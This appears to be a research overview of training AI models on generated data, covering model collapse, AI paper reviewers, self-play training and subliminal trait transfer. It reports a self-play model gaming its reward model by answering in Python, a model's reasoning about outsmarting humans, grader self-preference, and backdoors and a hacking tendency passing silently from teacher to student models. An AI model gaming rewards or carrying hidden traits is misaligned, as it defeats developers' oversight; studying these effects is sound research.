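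Perplexity also doesn't capture all of the damage. At temperature 0.9, SmolLM2's score for varied wording fell from 83 to 24, compared with 89 for human text. Under plain sampling, GPT-2's variety score instead rose to nearly 100 because its text had become incoherent, and its similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) retrained image generators on their own output. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality as the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and variety as the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. They also measured the overall distance between the two sets using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better.

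When each model learned only from its predecessor's images, quality and variety fell over five generations and FID rose. A faint cross-hatching in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and generated digits were illegible by the tenth. Another kind of GAN, trained on digits, got steadily worse over 100 generations.

Alemohammad and colleagues then kept all 70,000 real photographs in every training set, along with the images from every earlier model. Quality and variety still fell over six generations, but more slowly. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, but six generations are too few to show that. In the regression example with accumulating data, the error is also still rising at the sixth generation, when it reaches 1.49 times its starting value, even though it never exceeds 1.64 times that value. Their conclusion may still be right, because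 the cross-hatching may come from the network's design, and there is no reason to expect that kind of error to average out as data accumulate.

Adding fresh real data in each round worked better. With 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones per round, the diffusion model's FID settled at a level that did not depend on how much real data the first model was trained on. In simulations with Gaussians, a modest amount of generated data even helped, because it carried information from real samples used to train earlier models.

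### Why picking good-looking images costs variety

People who publish generated images usually publish the good ones. Image generators also have settings that make images more typical and better-looking but less varied. Alemohammad and colleagues treated hand-picking and these settings as the same kind of bias and used the settings to represent both, so no person picked any images.

With the bias, quality held steady or improved over the generations, but variety fell faster than without it. The digits stayed legible, but the images of each digit converged towards a single version. FID still rose because the generated set as a whole had moved away from the real one, even though each image looked right.

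A generator tends to make its worst mistakes on unusual images, since it had few examples of them to learn from. A rule that keeps only typical images therefore removes many mistakes, along with the unusual images that came out well. The next model learns from a narrower set, and what counts as typical for it is narrower still. In the Gaussian version, where the setting multiplies the variance by 0.7 each round, only 17% of the variance is left after five rounds, even with unlimited samples. Quality holds up because the sampling error that makes the mean drift shrinks along with the spread, so the mean soon stops moving and the model stays close to good examples.

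Anyone who judges one picture at a time would approve of the output throughout. The Gaussian simulations also show that when developers mix in real data, stronger selection reduces the amount of generated data they can add before it does harm.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their accumulation theorem on language models, including a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When each generated dataset replaced the last, the models got worse. When the datasets accumulated alongside the original data, performance stayed stable at every sampling temperature they tried. In a control, generated data replaced the old data but grew to the same total size as the accumulated data. The error on held-out text still rose, so size alone does not explain the benefit of accumulating data.

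Drayson and colleagues limited the size of the training set and drew it from human text, the latest model's output and earlier models' output. Including the earlier output made no significant difference compared with using only the latest. They point out that Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead trained on all the available text, which takes more computation as the pool grows. Together, the two results suggest that accumulation helps mostly because it keeps the human text and lets the total grow, and that old generated text adds little.

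### Filtering text of unknown origin

Drayson and colleagues built a detector for developers who cannot tell which web pages a model wrote. They trained it on human text from ten domains and text from 27 language models. It correctly classified 95% of texts from sources in its training data, and 86% of texts from new domains and a model not in that data.

They used the detector to weight passages rather than delete them. Each training set was drawn at random from a pool of human and generated passages, with a passage more likely to be drawn the more human the detector rated it. A passage could appear up to ten times. When the pool was half human and half generated text, models trained on the whole pool degraded over ten generations, while models trained on the weighted sample did not. Using the detector lowered final perplexity by 26% for GPT-2 under plain sampling, but by only 1.5% for SmolLM2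 at temperature 0.9, because there was less degradation to prevent.

Training on the weighted sample also worked better than using a perfect filter to remove every generated passage. Part of the gain may come from the sample having more examples than the human half of the pool. Still, the result indicates that some generated text is worth keeping, and that a detector with a noticeable error rate can be good enough when half the pool is human. Detection may be harder elsewhere, because the unfiltered models' text in this experiment became easier to detect as it got worse. Text from a stronger model that loses only its rare cases might be much harder to detect.

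Filters can also work when there is no human text in the pool. Drayson and colleagues report that in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues trained only on selected generated examples and came close to the performance of training on the original human data. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to specify how good such a selector has to be, because one that passes 95% of right answers can still ruin a model if it also passes every error of one kind, as in the earlier example of a verifier with a blind spot.

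### From new images to copies

A model can also lose variety by copying its training data. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained diffusion models on up to 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR-10, replacing the training set with the model's own output each time. They measured how far each generated image was from the nearest image in its training set. Early models produced new images, but the distance fell almost exponentially from one generation to the next, until the models could only reproduce their training images. When the experiment started with 1,024 photographs, the first model was already copying them.

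The training sets stayed the same size throughout, but their images bunched into tight clusters, so each set contained less information. The estimated entropy, which measures this information, predicted copying well and had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance. The overall variance predicted copying much less well; a set of images can cover the same range as before and still consist of near-duplicates.

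Shi and colleagues then selected training images for variety. They started with a random image and repeatedly added the candidate farthest from all those already chosen, using a separate image-recognition network to measure distance. In one test, the candidates were the real images and all earlier output. After eight rounds, FID was 44.7 with this selection and 75.7 with random selection.

The selection procedure favoured real images, although nothing in it identifies them as real. In a test with faces, 65% of the images it chose in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection. Generated images had clustered together, so the real ones stood out because they were far from their neighbours.

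Selecting for variety also offset the harm from selecting for looks. On handwritten digits, a setting that sharpens images made the digits clearer but nearly identical within each class, with an FID of 66.2 after eight rounds. Also selecting for variety lowered the FID to 22.4.

### Forecasting which rare cases disappear

Retraining a model many times to learn whether it will lose a rare category takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead trained many models for a single generation each, recorded how the output depended on the number of rare examples in the training set, and used this to calculate what would happen over six rounds. They finalized these forecasts before running the full chains to test them.

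In their experiment with clothing pictures, each training set had 128 images, including 72 new real ones. Bags made up 20% of the real data and T-shirts the rest. The researchers counted a chain of models as a failure if its most typical bags fell below half their real share. After six rounds, 9% of chains had failed. The failure rate was 35% when the researchers added random disturbances to the generated images between rounds. Without the disturbances, the typical bags kept 82% of their real share on average, compared with the 57% mentioned earlier.

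The forecasts missed the observed failure rates by about 3 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each model copies the proportions in its training set, missed by about 11 points. In tests on two-dimensional data with ten kinds of model, including a small GAN and an autoregressive model, the average error was below 6 points for nine. It was 16 points for the tenth, a diffusion sampler whose errors built up from round to round. A test of one generation cannot detect this buildup.

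A developer could use such a forecast to decide how much real data to collect. When 112 of the 128 images were real, the failure rate under disturbance was 8%. But someone has to name the rare category and define its typical members beforehand. The experiment also covered only one pair of clothing types and very small training sets.

### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

In a September 2026 study, *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues trained language models to review scientific papers, then trained new reviewer models on the reviews those models wrote. The output was itself a form of checking, unlike the text or pictures in the experiments above, which people might still check.

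Ho and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on official reviews from 2018 to 2023 for ICLR, a large AI conference. This first reviewer then wrote reviews of papers submitted to the 2024 conference. Ho and colleagues next trained four successors, also starting from Llama 3.1 8B, on equal numbers of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% came from the first reviewer and the rest from the conference. All four reviewed the same 2,000 papers, which were not used in this training. On the ICLR scale, a 3 means rejection and a 6 means just above the threshold for acceptance. Rating entropy measures how evenly a model's ratings are spread across the scale.

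| Generated reviews in training | Share of ratings that were 6 | Share of ratings that were 3 | Rating entropy | Average distance between reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.4% | 20.1% | 2.31 | 0.159 |
| 33% | 43.3% | 8.9% | 2.14 | 0.153 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 11.2% | 2.18 | 0.142 |

When one third of the training reviews were generated, the model gave the rejecting score less than half as often. Adding more generated reviews did not narrow the ratings any further, but it made independent reviews of the same paper more alike, by about 11% in total. For one paper on video generation, the model trained only on official reviews listed several different weaknesses, while the one trained only on generated reviews repeated that the results were not convincing.

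The change mainly affected weak papers. When an official reviewer gave a 3, the model trained on official reviews also gave a 3 in 36.0% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the model trained on generated reviews. The share of these cases that received a 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%. Overall agreement with official recommendations fell only from 74.6% to 72.5%. A conference that monitored overall agreement would see a small drop, even though its automatic reviewer had become much less likely to reject papers that human reviewers rejected.

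Ho and colleagues added another round of training to test whether the effect lasted. They compared descendants of the model trained on 33% generated reviews with descendants of the model trained on none. After a round of only official reviews, the two lines wrote about equally varied reviews. But when the new round included generated reviews, the line with earlier exposure wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3% to 8% more alike. Training on human data thus appeared to restore variety, but the model remained more susceptible to the effects of further generated data. Each line also trained on reviews by its own predecessor, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect persisted through the model or its training data.

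Ho and colleagues partly repaired the model trained on generated reviews without retraining it, using only one official review for each of 500 papers. They had the model process each official review and its own review of the same paper, averaged the difference between its internal states across the papers, and added part of that average to its internal states whenever it wrote. Agreement with official recommendations rose from 72.5% to 73.4%, and reviews of different papers became slightly more varied. But reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance falling from 0.142 to 0.132, which is worse for a conference that wants several independent opinions on each paper.

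These losses are small compared with the earlier gains from training on human reviews. Before any training on reviews, the original Llama model had a distance of 0.075 between reviews of the same paper and agreed with official recommendations 34% of the time. The reviewer model last trained only on generated reviews still did far better.

The study covers one family of models, one conference and two rounds of retraining. Its measures of variety may partly reflect style, and no person judged whether the reviews had become worse at finding real flaws. Some official reviews may also have been written with help from AI. Greater agreement between reviewers isn't always bad, since some disagreement is noise. The drop in rejections of weak papers is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer's main job is to judge whether a paper is good enough to accept.

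### Whether collapse matters in practice

Schaeffer and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper, *Position*, that the most pessimistic predictions depend on conditions that poorly match how developers train models. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper also argues that collapse, in the sense of vanishing variance, is usually too slow to matter in practice. Several of the experiments support these arguments. The worst results came from loops that discarded all human data or used beam search. Keeping the original data, adding fresh data or filtering the pool reduced the damage, and developers can do all three.

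Shi and colleagues reply that the quality and variety of images deteriorate within a few rounds, long before the variance approaches zero. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) stresses that models forget rare content first, because generated data tends to leave it out. It adds that few researchers have studied the long-run effects of many models training on each other's output, which is closer to what happens on the web than one model training on its own.

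The reviewer study is the best evidence here that collapse in this narrower sense can occur under ordinary conditions. Two thirds of the training reviews were official, the method of generating text was ordinary, and a single round halved the share of rejecting scores. The study is also the clearest case of an average hiding the damage, though averages don't always hide it. In the clothing experiment, the share of images labelled as bags looked normal while typical bags disappeared, but a version of the Fréchet distance rose from 12.3 to 20.5. Someone monitoring that distance could have known that something was wrong, but not that the problem was with bags.

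The two sides are therefore mostly describing different kinds of damage. The experiments give little reason to expect a commercial model to break down altogether if its developer keeps human data, but good reason to expect it to lose uncommon outputs, and an average score probably wouldn't show which ones. The size of this loss in a commercial model is uncertain, because the language models in these experiments had between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, and most of the experiments fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

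### What people contributed and what filters did

No one in these experiments looked through the generated examples and chose which to keep. People supplied the photographs, Wikipedia articles and conference reviews, and the texts used to train the detector to recognize human writing. The experiments therefore show the value of human data much more directly than the value of human selection. The closest they came to human selection was a setting that imitated people picking the best-looking images. This setting protected quality but sped up the loss of variety.

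Automatic filters did two jobs well. The text detector worked at least as well as knowing exactly which passages were human-written, as long as half the pool was human-written. Another filter selected images that were distant from one another, which a person could hardly do by eye. A person can judge whether an image looks good from that image alone, but judging whether it is redundant requires comparing it with all the others, and a set of 32,768 images contains about 537 million pairs.

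However, the filters could only select from the data in the pool. They picked out human data or gave it more weight when the pool contained any. When the pool held only the latest model's output, selecting for variety slowed the decline but could not bring back a kind of image that the model no longer produced.

Selecting for distance can also favour malformed images, which can be as far from their neighbours as rare and valuable ones. Shi and colleagues warn that their procedure can stretch the range of images too far. A person might correct this by checking only the most distant images and discarding the malformed ones, which would take far less work than reviewing the whole set. None of these experiments tested distance selection combined with this kind of human review.

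## Experiments in which a model sets its own tasks or grades its own answers

Researchers ran the retraining experiments to learn how to keep a model from getting worse. Other researchers train models on their own output to improve them, which requires tasks and a grade for every answer. People used to provide both. Since 2022, developers have handed first the grading and then the tasks to the models.

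### Grading by written principles

In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises draft answers using these principles, and the revised answers become training examples. A model also picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and these choices replace human rankings in RLHF. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the overview of a textbook chapter, calls Constitutional AI the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

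The same overview gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Averaging removes only the noise. Suppose people pick the better of two answers 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority vote of 25 people is then right about 98% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than any one of these people, but if it always gets the same 10% of comparisons wrong, asking it 25 times doesn't make it more accurate.

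One known bias of model graders is self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output. Even a small bias could matter in training and be hard to detect. If it added 0.1 to the score of the grader's own answers, on the scale that InstructGPT's reward model used, the grader would prefer its own answer in 52.5% of comparisons between equally good answers. A developer would need at least 1,500 such comparisons to tell that from chance. Training would meanwhile apply the bias to every answer, and repeated selection would compound its effect. Manning suggests repeated sampling and tournament rankings as remedies, though repeated sampling mainly helps with an inconsistent grader. The overview also describes a common division of labour, in which people grade the hard or sensitive cases and models grade the rest.

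### A model that judges itself

Constitutional AI does not specify which model does the grading. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which score their own answers and are then trained to raise those scores. Kuba, Gu and colleagues combined this with self-play in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), so that a model also wrote the tasks.

In one experiment, a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote instructions as the Challenger and answered them as the Solver. A separate reward model scored the answers. The Solver's reward was the score, and the Challenger's was minus the Solver's average score, so the Challenger learned to write instructions that the Solver handled badly. After 500 rounds it was writing questions about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,500 it was writing requests for a new programming language combining Python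 and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

In some runs the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most questions in Python, whether or not code was useful, because that reward model scored it highly. They also found that higher scores from this reward model did not improve results on AlpacaEval, a separate test of instruction-following, and switched to another reward model. They then added a self-reward, in which a frozen copy of the original model scored each exchange from 0 to 7, and report that this allowed training to continue more or less indefinitely.

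The seven points cover whether the task is identifiable, the instruction clear, and the response understandable, relevant, useful, well written and likely to please. None directly covers whether the response is true. The paper prints one answer, about building a submarine, that gives the pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The correct figure is about 11 times. This is only one answer from a very small model, but an answer with this kind of error could earn full marks on the scale.

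On AlpacaEval, where another model compared the answers, the self-play model beat the original 40.6% of the time. Against itself, the original would win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. A model trained on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%, so self-play nearly matched it without such a set. When self-play started from that trained model, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the self-reward and fell to 40.0% without it. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation. Performance dropped on some other kinds of user question, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to the orderly style of the Challenger's instructions.

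### One round of Absolute Zero

A model can learn to exploit a reward model, as the Solver did. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with a program that runs code. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the output it produces, such as a program that doubles a number and adds one, with input 3 and output 7. In the first type of task, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In the third, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program.

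1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, under instructions to make them different.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it fails, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package that could harm the computer, or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the task, so Python supplies the correct answer.
3. The same model, in its other role, tries to solve the task with one part hidden. It makes several attempts so that the system can estimate how hard the task is.
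4. Python checks each answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and one in the wrong format −1. The model also earns a reward for having proposed the task, which depends on its success rate in solving it.
5. Training adjusts the model using both rewards. Valid tasks go into a store from which later rounds draw examples.

If r̄ is the share of successful attempts, the reward for proposing a valid task is

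$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task that the model always or never solves earns no reward, because the model has little to learn from it. Among other tasks, harder ones earn more. If the model has probability p of solving a task and makes n attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26, so the model earns the most by proposing tasks it solves about a quarter of the time. As the model improves, those tasks earn less, and it has to propose harder ones.

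Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one task to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have managed without it. Other developers had already pretrained the model on a huge amount of text and code. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three types of task, the instructions for proposing them, the forbidden packages, the rewards and the length of training.

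### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Code, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
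| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The mathematics gains are more surprising because the training tasks were all about code. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best model that others had trained on human-curated questions.

That record depended partly on the starting model. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it started from the general version of Qwen2.5 instead of the one specialised in code, while a method using 57,000 curated questions scored 48.6 from the same general model. Self-play therefore came within 1.8 points without human questions, but it needed a better starting model to score higher. The score fell by only 1.4 points when Zhao and colleagues trained the model to solve tasks but not to propose them.

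Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", in which the Llama model, while reasoning its way to an answer, wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They describe several instances of worrying reasoning but give no rate and no comparison with the model before training, so it's unclear whether self-play caused them. A strange sentence from a fairly weak model also isn't evidence of a plan. But the reward depended on the format and the final answer, so the training did not discourage such reasoning as long as the answer was right. They write that the method "still necessitates oversight" and list the safe management of self-improving systems as a problem they did not address. Someone found the passage by reading the output, a form of oversight that the training loop does not include.

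### Doing without a verifier

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that Python can check. R-Zero, a self-play method from 2025, tries to address this by having the model answer a question several times and treating the most common answer as correct. This works only for questions with short, comparable answers. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a correct answer.

One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second model, the Generator, answers the question without the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the Generator would have been to write the same answer if it had seen the hint:

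$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log \pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\right]$$

Here q is the question, h is the hint, a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the answer, and π is the probability that the Generator gives to each token. If the hint makes every token half as likely, δ is log 2 (about 0.69). If the Generator didn't need the hint, δ is near zero. The Proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. The Generator answers each question with and without the hint, and is trained to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

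δ measures whether a hint changed the answer, and a wrong hint can change an answer too. Nothing in the loop checks that the new answer is better. The paper's theorem assumes that it usually is. Huang and colleagues also discard the half of the pairs with the largest δ, partly because a hint with a big effect may simply have given the answer away. In the remaining pairs δ averaged around 0.05, meaning that a typical token of the first answer became about 5% less likely.

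The gains were correspondingly small. After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven numbers in that average are different ways of scoring one instruction-following test. On conversation, the Llama model improved by 3.7 points and the Qwen model got slightly worse, even though the judge was a larger Qwen model and self-preference might have favoured the smaller one.

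People still shape this loop through many small rules. The Proposer's instructions list the kinds of request to write and limit mathematics to about one in six. Filters remove preferred answers that are more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected ones, very repetitive text, and answers that begin by copying the question. Each rule guards against something that a model might learn to exploit and that a person had to anticipate.

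### Starting from random weights

These methods all start from a model that has already learned from human writing. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started with two networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language. A machine runs them, and the learner trains to predict their output one byte at a time.

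Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. A program can earn that reward by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead rewarded a program when training on its output would change the learner's weights along the same line as the learner's recent learning. They report choosing this reward after comparing several in small experiments.

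The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers within 512 rounds, while random sampling from the same language would be expected to take more than 53,000. The learner also became steadily better at predicting text, images and music as the amount of computation grew, although it had not trained on any of them. It had apparently picked up patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying and repetition. It could not learn facts about the world this way, because it was given none, and Cowsik and colleagues do not present the method as a replacement for natural data. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the results hold for larger models.

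People were still involved, because Cowsik and colleagues tuned the training settings by testing the networks on web text and DNA, although the networks never trained on either.

| Method | Starting model | Source of the reward | Other choices people made | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | Pretrained and tuned to follow instructions | A separate reward model and a seven-point scale | Instructions for writing tasks | After a set number of rounds |
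| Absolute Zero | Pretrained | Python's output | Types of task, forbidden packages | After a set number of rounds |
| G-Zero | Pretrained, in one case also tuned to follow instructions | Changes in the model's own probabilities | Kinds of request, filters on answers | After two rounds |
| Self-play pretraining | Random weights | Fit with the learner's recent progress | Programming language, settings tuned on natural data | After about 34 billion tokens |

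### How much a little human data helps

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that self-play methods such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero plateau quickly and can get worse with further training. When they ran R-Zero, the variety of its questions, measured by how many different word pairs they contained, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The measure then recovered, but mostly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more word pairs. The questions also got harder, again largely because of their length. A developer watching only variety and difficulty would have thought that training was going well.

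Their own method, R-Few, adds a small number of questions and answers from WebInstruct, a dataset of 232,000 examples that other researchers had collected from the web. The model that writes questions receives zero to five of these examples at a time. The model that answers trains on human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

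| Training | Human examples | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Training on 5% of the data matched training on all of it for the larger model, but scored 3.6 points lower for the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results fit the idea that a stronger model needs fewer human examples to avoid drifting during training.

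The comparison with R-Zero overstates the benefit of the human data, because R-Few also changed how the model picks questions to train on. When Yu and colleagues removed that step from the 5% version, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores averaged about 55.3. Choosing questions of suitable difficulty therefore accounted for close to half of the 3-point advantage over R-Zero. SPICE, another method in their comparison, used no labelled examples but generated its questions from a large collection of documents, and it scored 51.4 and 55.4. Human writing may therefore help either as labelled examples or as source material for questions.

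The clearer benefit was stability, as R-Few's questions kept their length and variety throughout training. Developers also had some control through their choice of examples, since examples from a given field generally improved the model most in that field. A few thousand examples are few enough for people to read, unlike a web corpus.

### Whether reading the data would be enough

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a developer could read everything a model produced before another model trained on it and still miss something important. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers prompt a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the numbers alone, which contain no mention of cats.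 When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, with enthusiasm. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open Qwen model. Others have found it in Google's Gemma.

Part of the explanation is mathematical, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. One training step of size η that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

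$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about, so copying the teacher on numbers tends to pull the student towards the teacher in general. The argument doesn't show that any particular trait will transfer, and it fails if the student and teacher started from different weights.

Researchers disagree about how closely the teacher and student models must match. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and found no transfer. The share of answers naming dogs rose the most, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and several rates fell.

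In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked harder for weak effects. They used families of small models that differ in one respect at a time, such as the initial weights or the order of the pretraining data. In each family, they trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical rise in those cases.

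| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared model isn't necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The percentages come from a search over many training settings, some of which also damaged the students' general ability, so ordinary use shouldn't be expected to produce the same rates. The main models had only 160 million parameters, which may be why the results differ from those for larger chat models.

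Tang and colleagues also tested what in the numbers carried the trait. They counted how often the teacher began a sequence with each number, then took sequences from an ordinary model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The resulting sequences had no order or meaning, yet they still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers traced the transfer to a small set of positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student mostly prevented the transfer.

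A person reading the sequences would see only numbers. Reading more examples can help reviewers find a rare defect, but not one they have practically no chance of recognising.

Another form of distillation gives reviewers even less to read. In one set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The student still acquired the teacher's preference, and a few hundred distinct texts were enough to produce about 90% of the effect. Excluding animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, which means that much of it came through the probabilities of words that never appeared in the text.

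A developer could run into this in a fairly ordinary situation. Suppose a fine-tuned model turns out to have a bad habit, so the developer goes back to the clean base model and trains it on the fine-tuned model's best answers, after removing every answer that shows the habit. The teacher and student share a base model, and traits pass most easily between models that do. An unrelated company's model would be a safer teacher in this one respect.

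Testing the student for the habit would help, but testers have to know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's numbers can also strengthen related traits in the student, so a test for one favourite colour could miss a shift towards a similar one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying acquired traits from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. Tang and colleagues recommend examining what the teacher was trained on, because two teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

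### From favourite animals to unsafe behaviour

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits more complex than a harmless liking for owls can also pass from teacher to student this way, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. In its final experiment, the teacher tended to hack in a task where it acted as an agent. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes and won 43.2% of the games. Students stayed below their teachers' level throughout, and one of the complex traits transferred to a significant degree only with the teacher's full probabilities.

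This is stronger evidence about safety than the self-play papers provide. Those papers tested mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction-following, and such scores can't show whether a model became more likely to help with harmful requests. They do report other changes in behaviour. R-Zero's questions grew long and repetitive, and the Solver in Language Self-Play answered in Python. R-Zero also improved Qwen3-8B-Base on the reasoning tests that Yu and colleagues used. But when Huang and colleagues trained the same model with R-Zero, its average on their broader set of tests fell from 33.95 to 32.59, mainly because it followed instructions less well. Self-play can evidently weaken abilities that its reward doesn't measure. Refusing dangerous requests could be one of them, and a developer could check by running the same safety tests before and after training.

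### Where a program grades better than a person

For some tasks, such as checking what a given program returns, Python is a better grader than people. People often disagree about which answer is better, as InstructGPT's labelers did, and they tire and respond to a confident style. Python's verdicts stay consistent over thousands of answers and aren't biased toward its own writing. Replacing people with Python on these tasks removes errors from the grades and makes it possible to check every answer.

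The larger gain came with a check from outside the model. Absolute Zero, which used a program as verifier, gained 10.2 points, while G-Zero, which had no such program, gained between 1 and 1.5. The tests and models differ too much for an exact comparison. Zhao and colleagues suggest extending Absolute Zero's approach to formal mathematics, where a program checks every step of a proof. They cite an earlier system, Minimo, in which one agent proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them.

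The advantage holds only for what the program tests. In the tasks where the model writes a program, Absolute Zero shows it half of the examples and grades it on the other half, so it can't pass by memorising the answers it has seen. This is a sensible precaution, but people had to build it in. Other checks are looser. The system accepts a program as predictable if two runs agree, so a program that gives a different answer once in 100 runs would pass about 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues limited the check to two runs to save computation. More runs would catch more of these programs, and a person reading the code might see the random step at once.

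## Experiments on people who check generated content and agents

A person who reads a program may notice errors that Python did not detect, and rules on human oversight generally assume that people notice such errors. In one of the simplest experiments to test this assumption, people look at a picture of a face and say whether a generator made it.

### Telling generated faces from photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, mixed 400 photographs of real faces with 400 faces made by a GAN. Each of 315 people judged 128 of them. Their average accuracy was 48.2%, according to Scientific American, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 219 people first learned which flaws to look for and were told after each answer whether they were right. Their accuracy was 59%, according to Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025),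 in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. A third group rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

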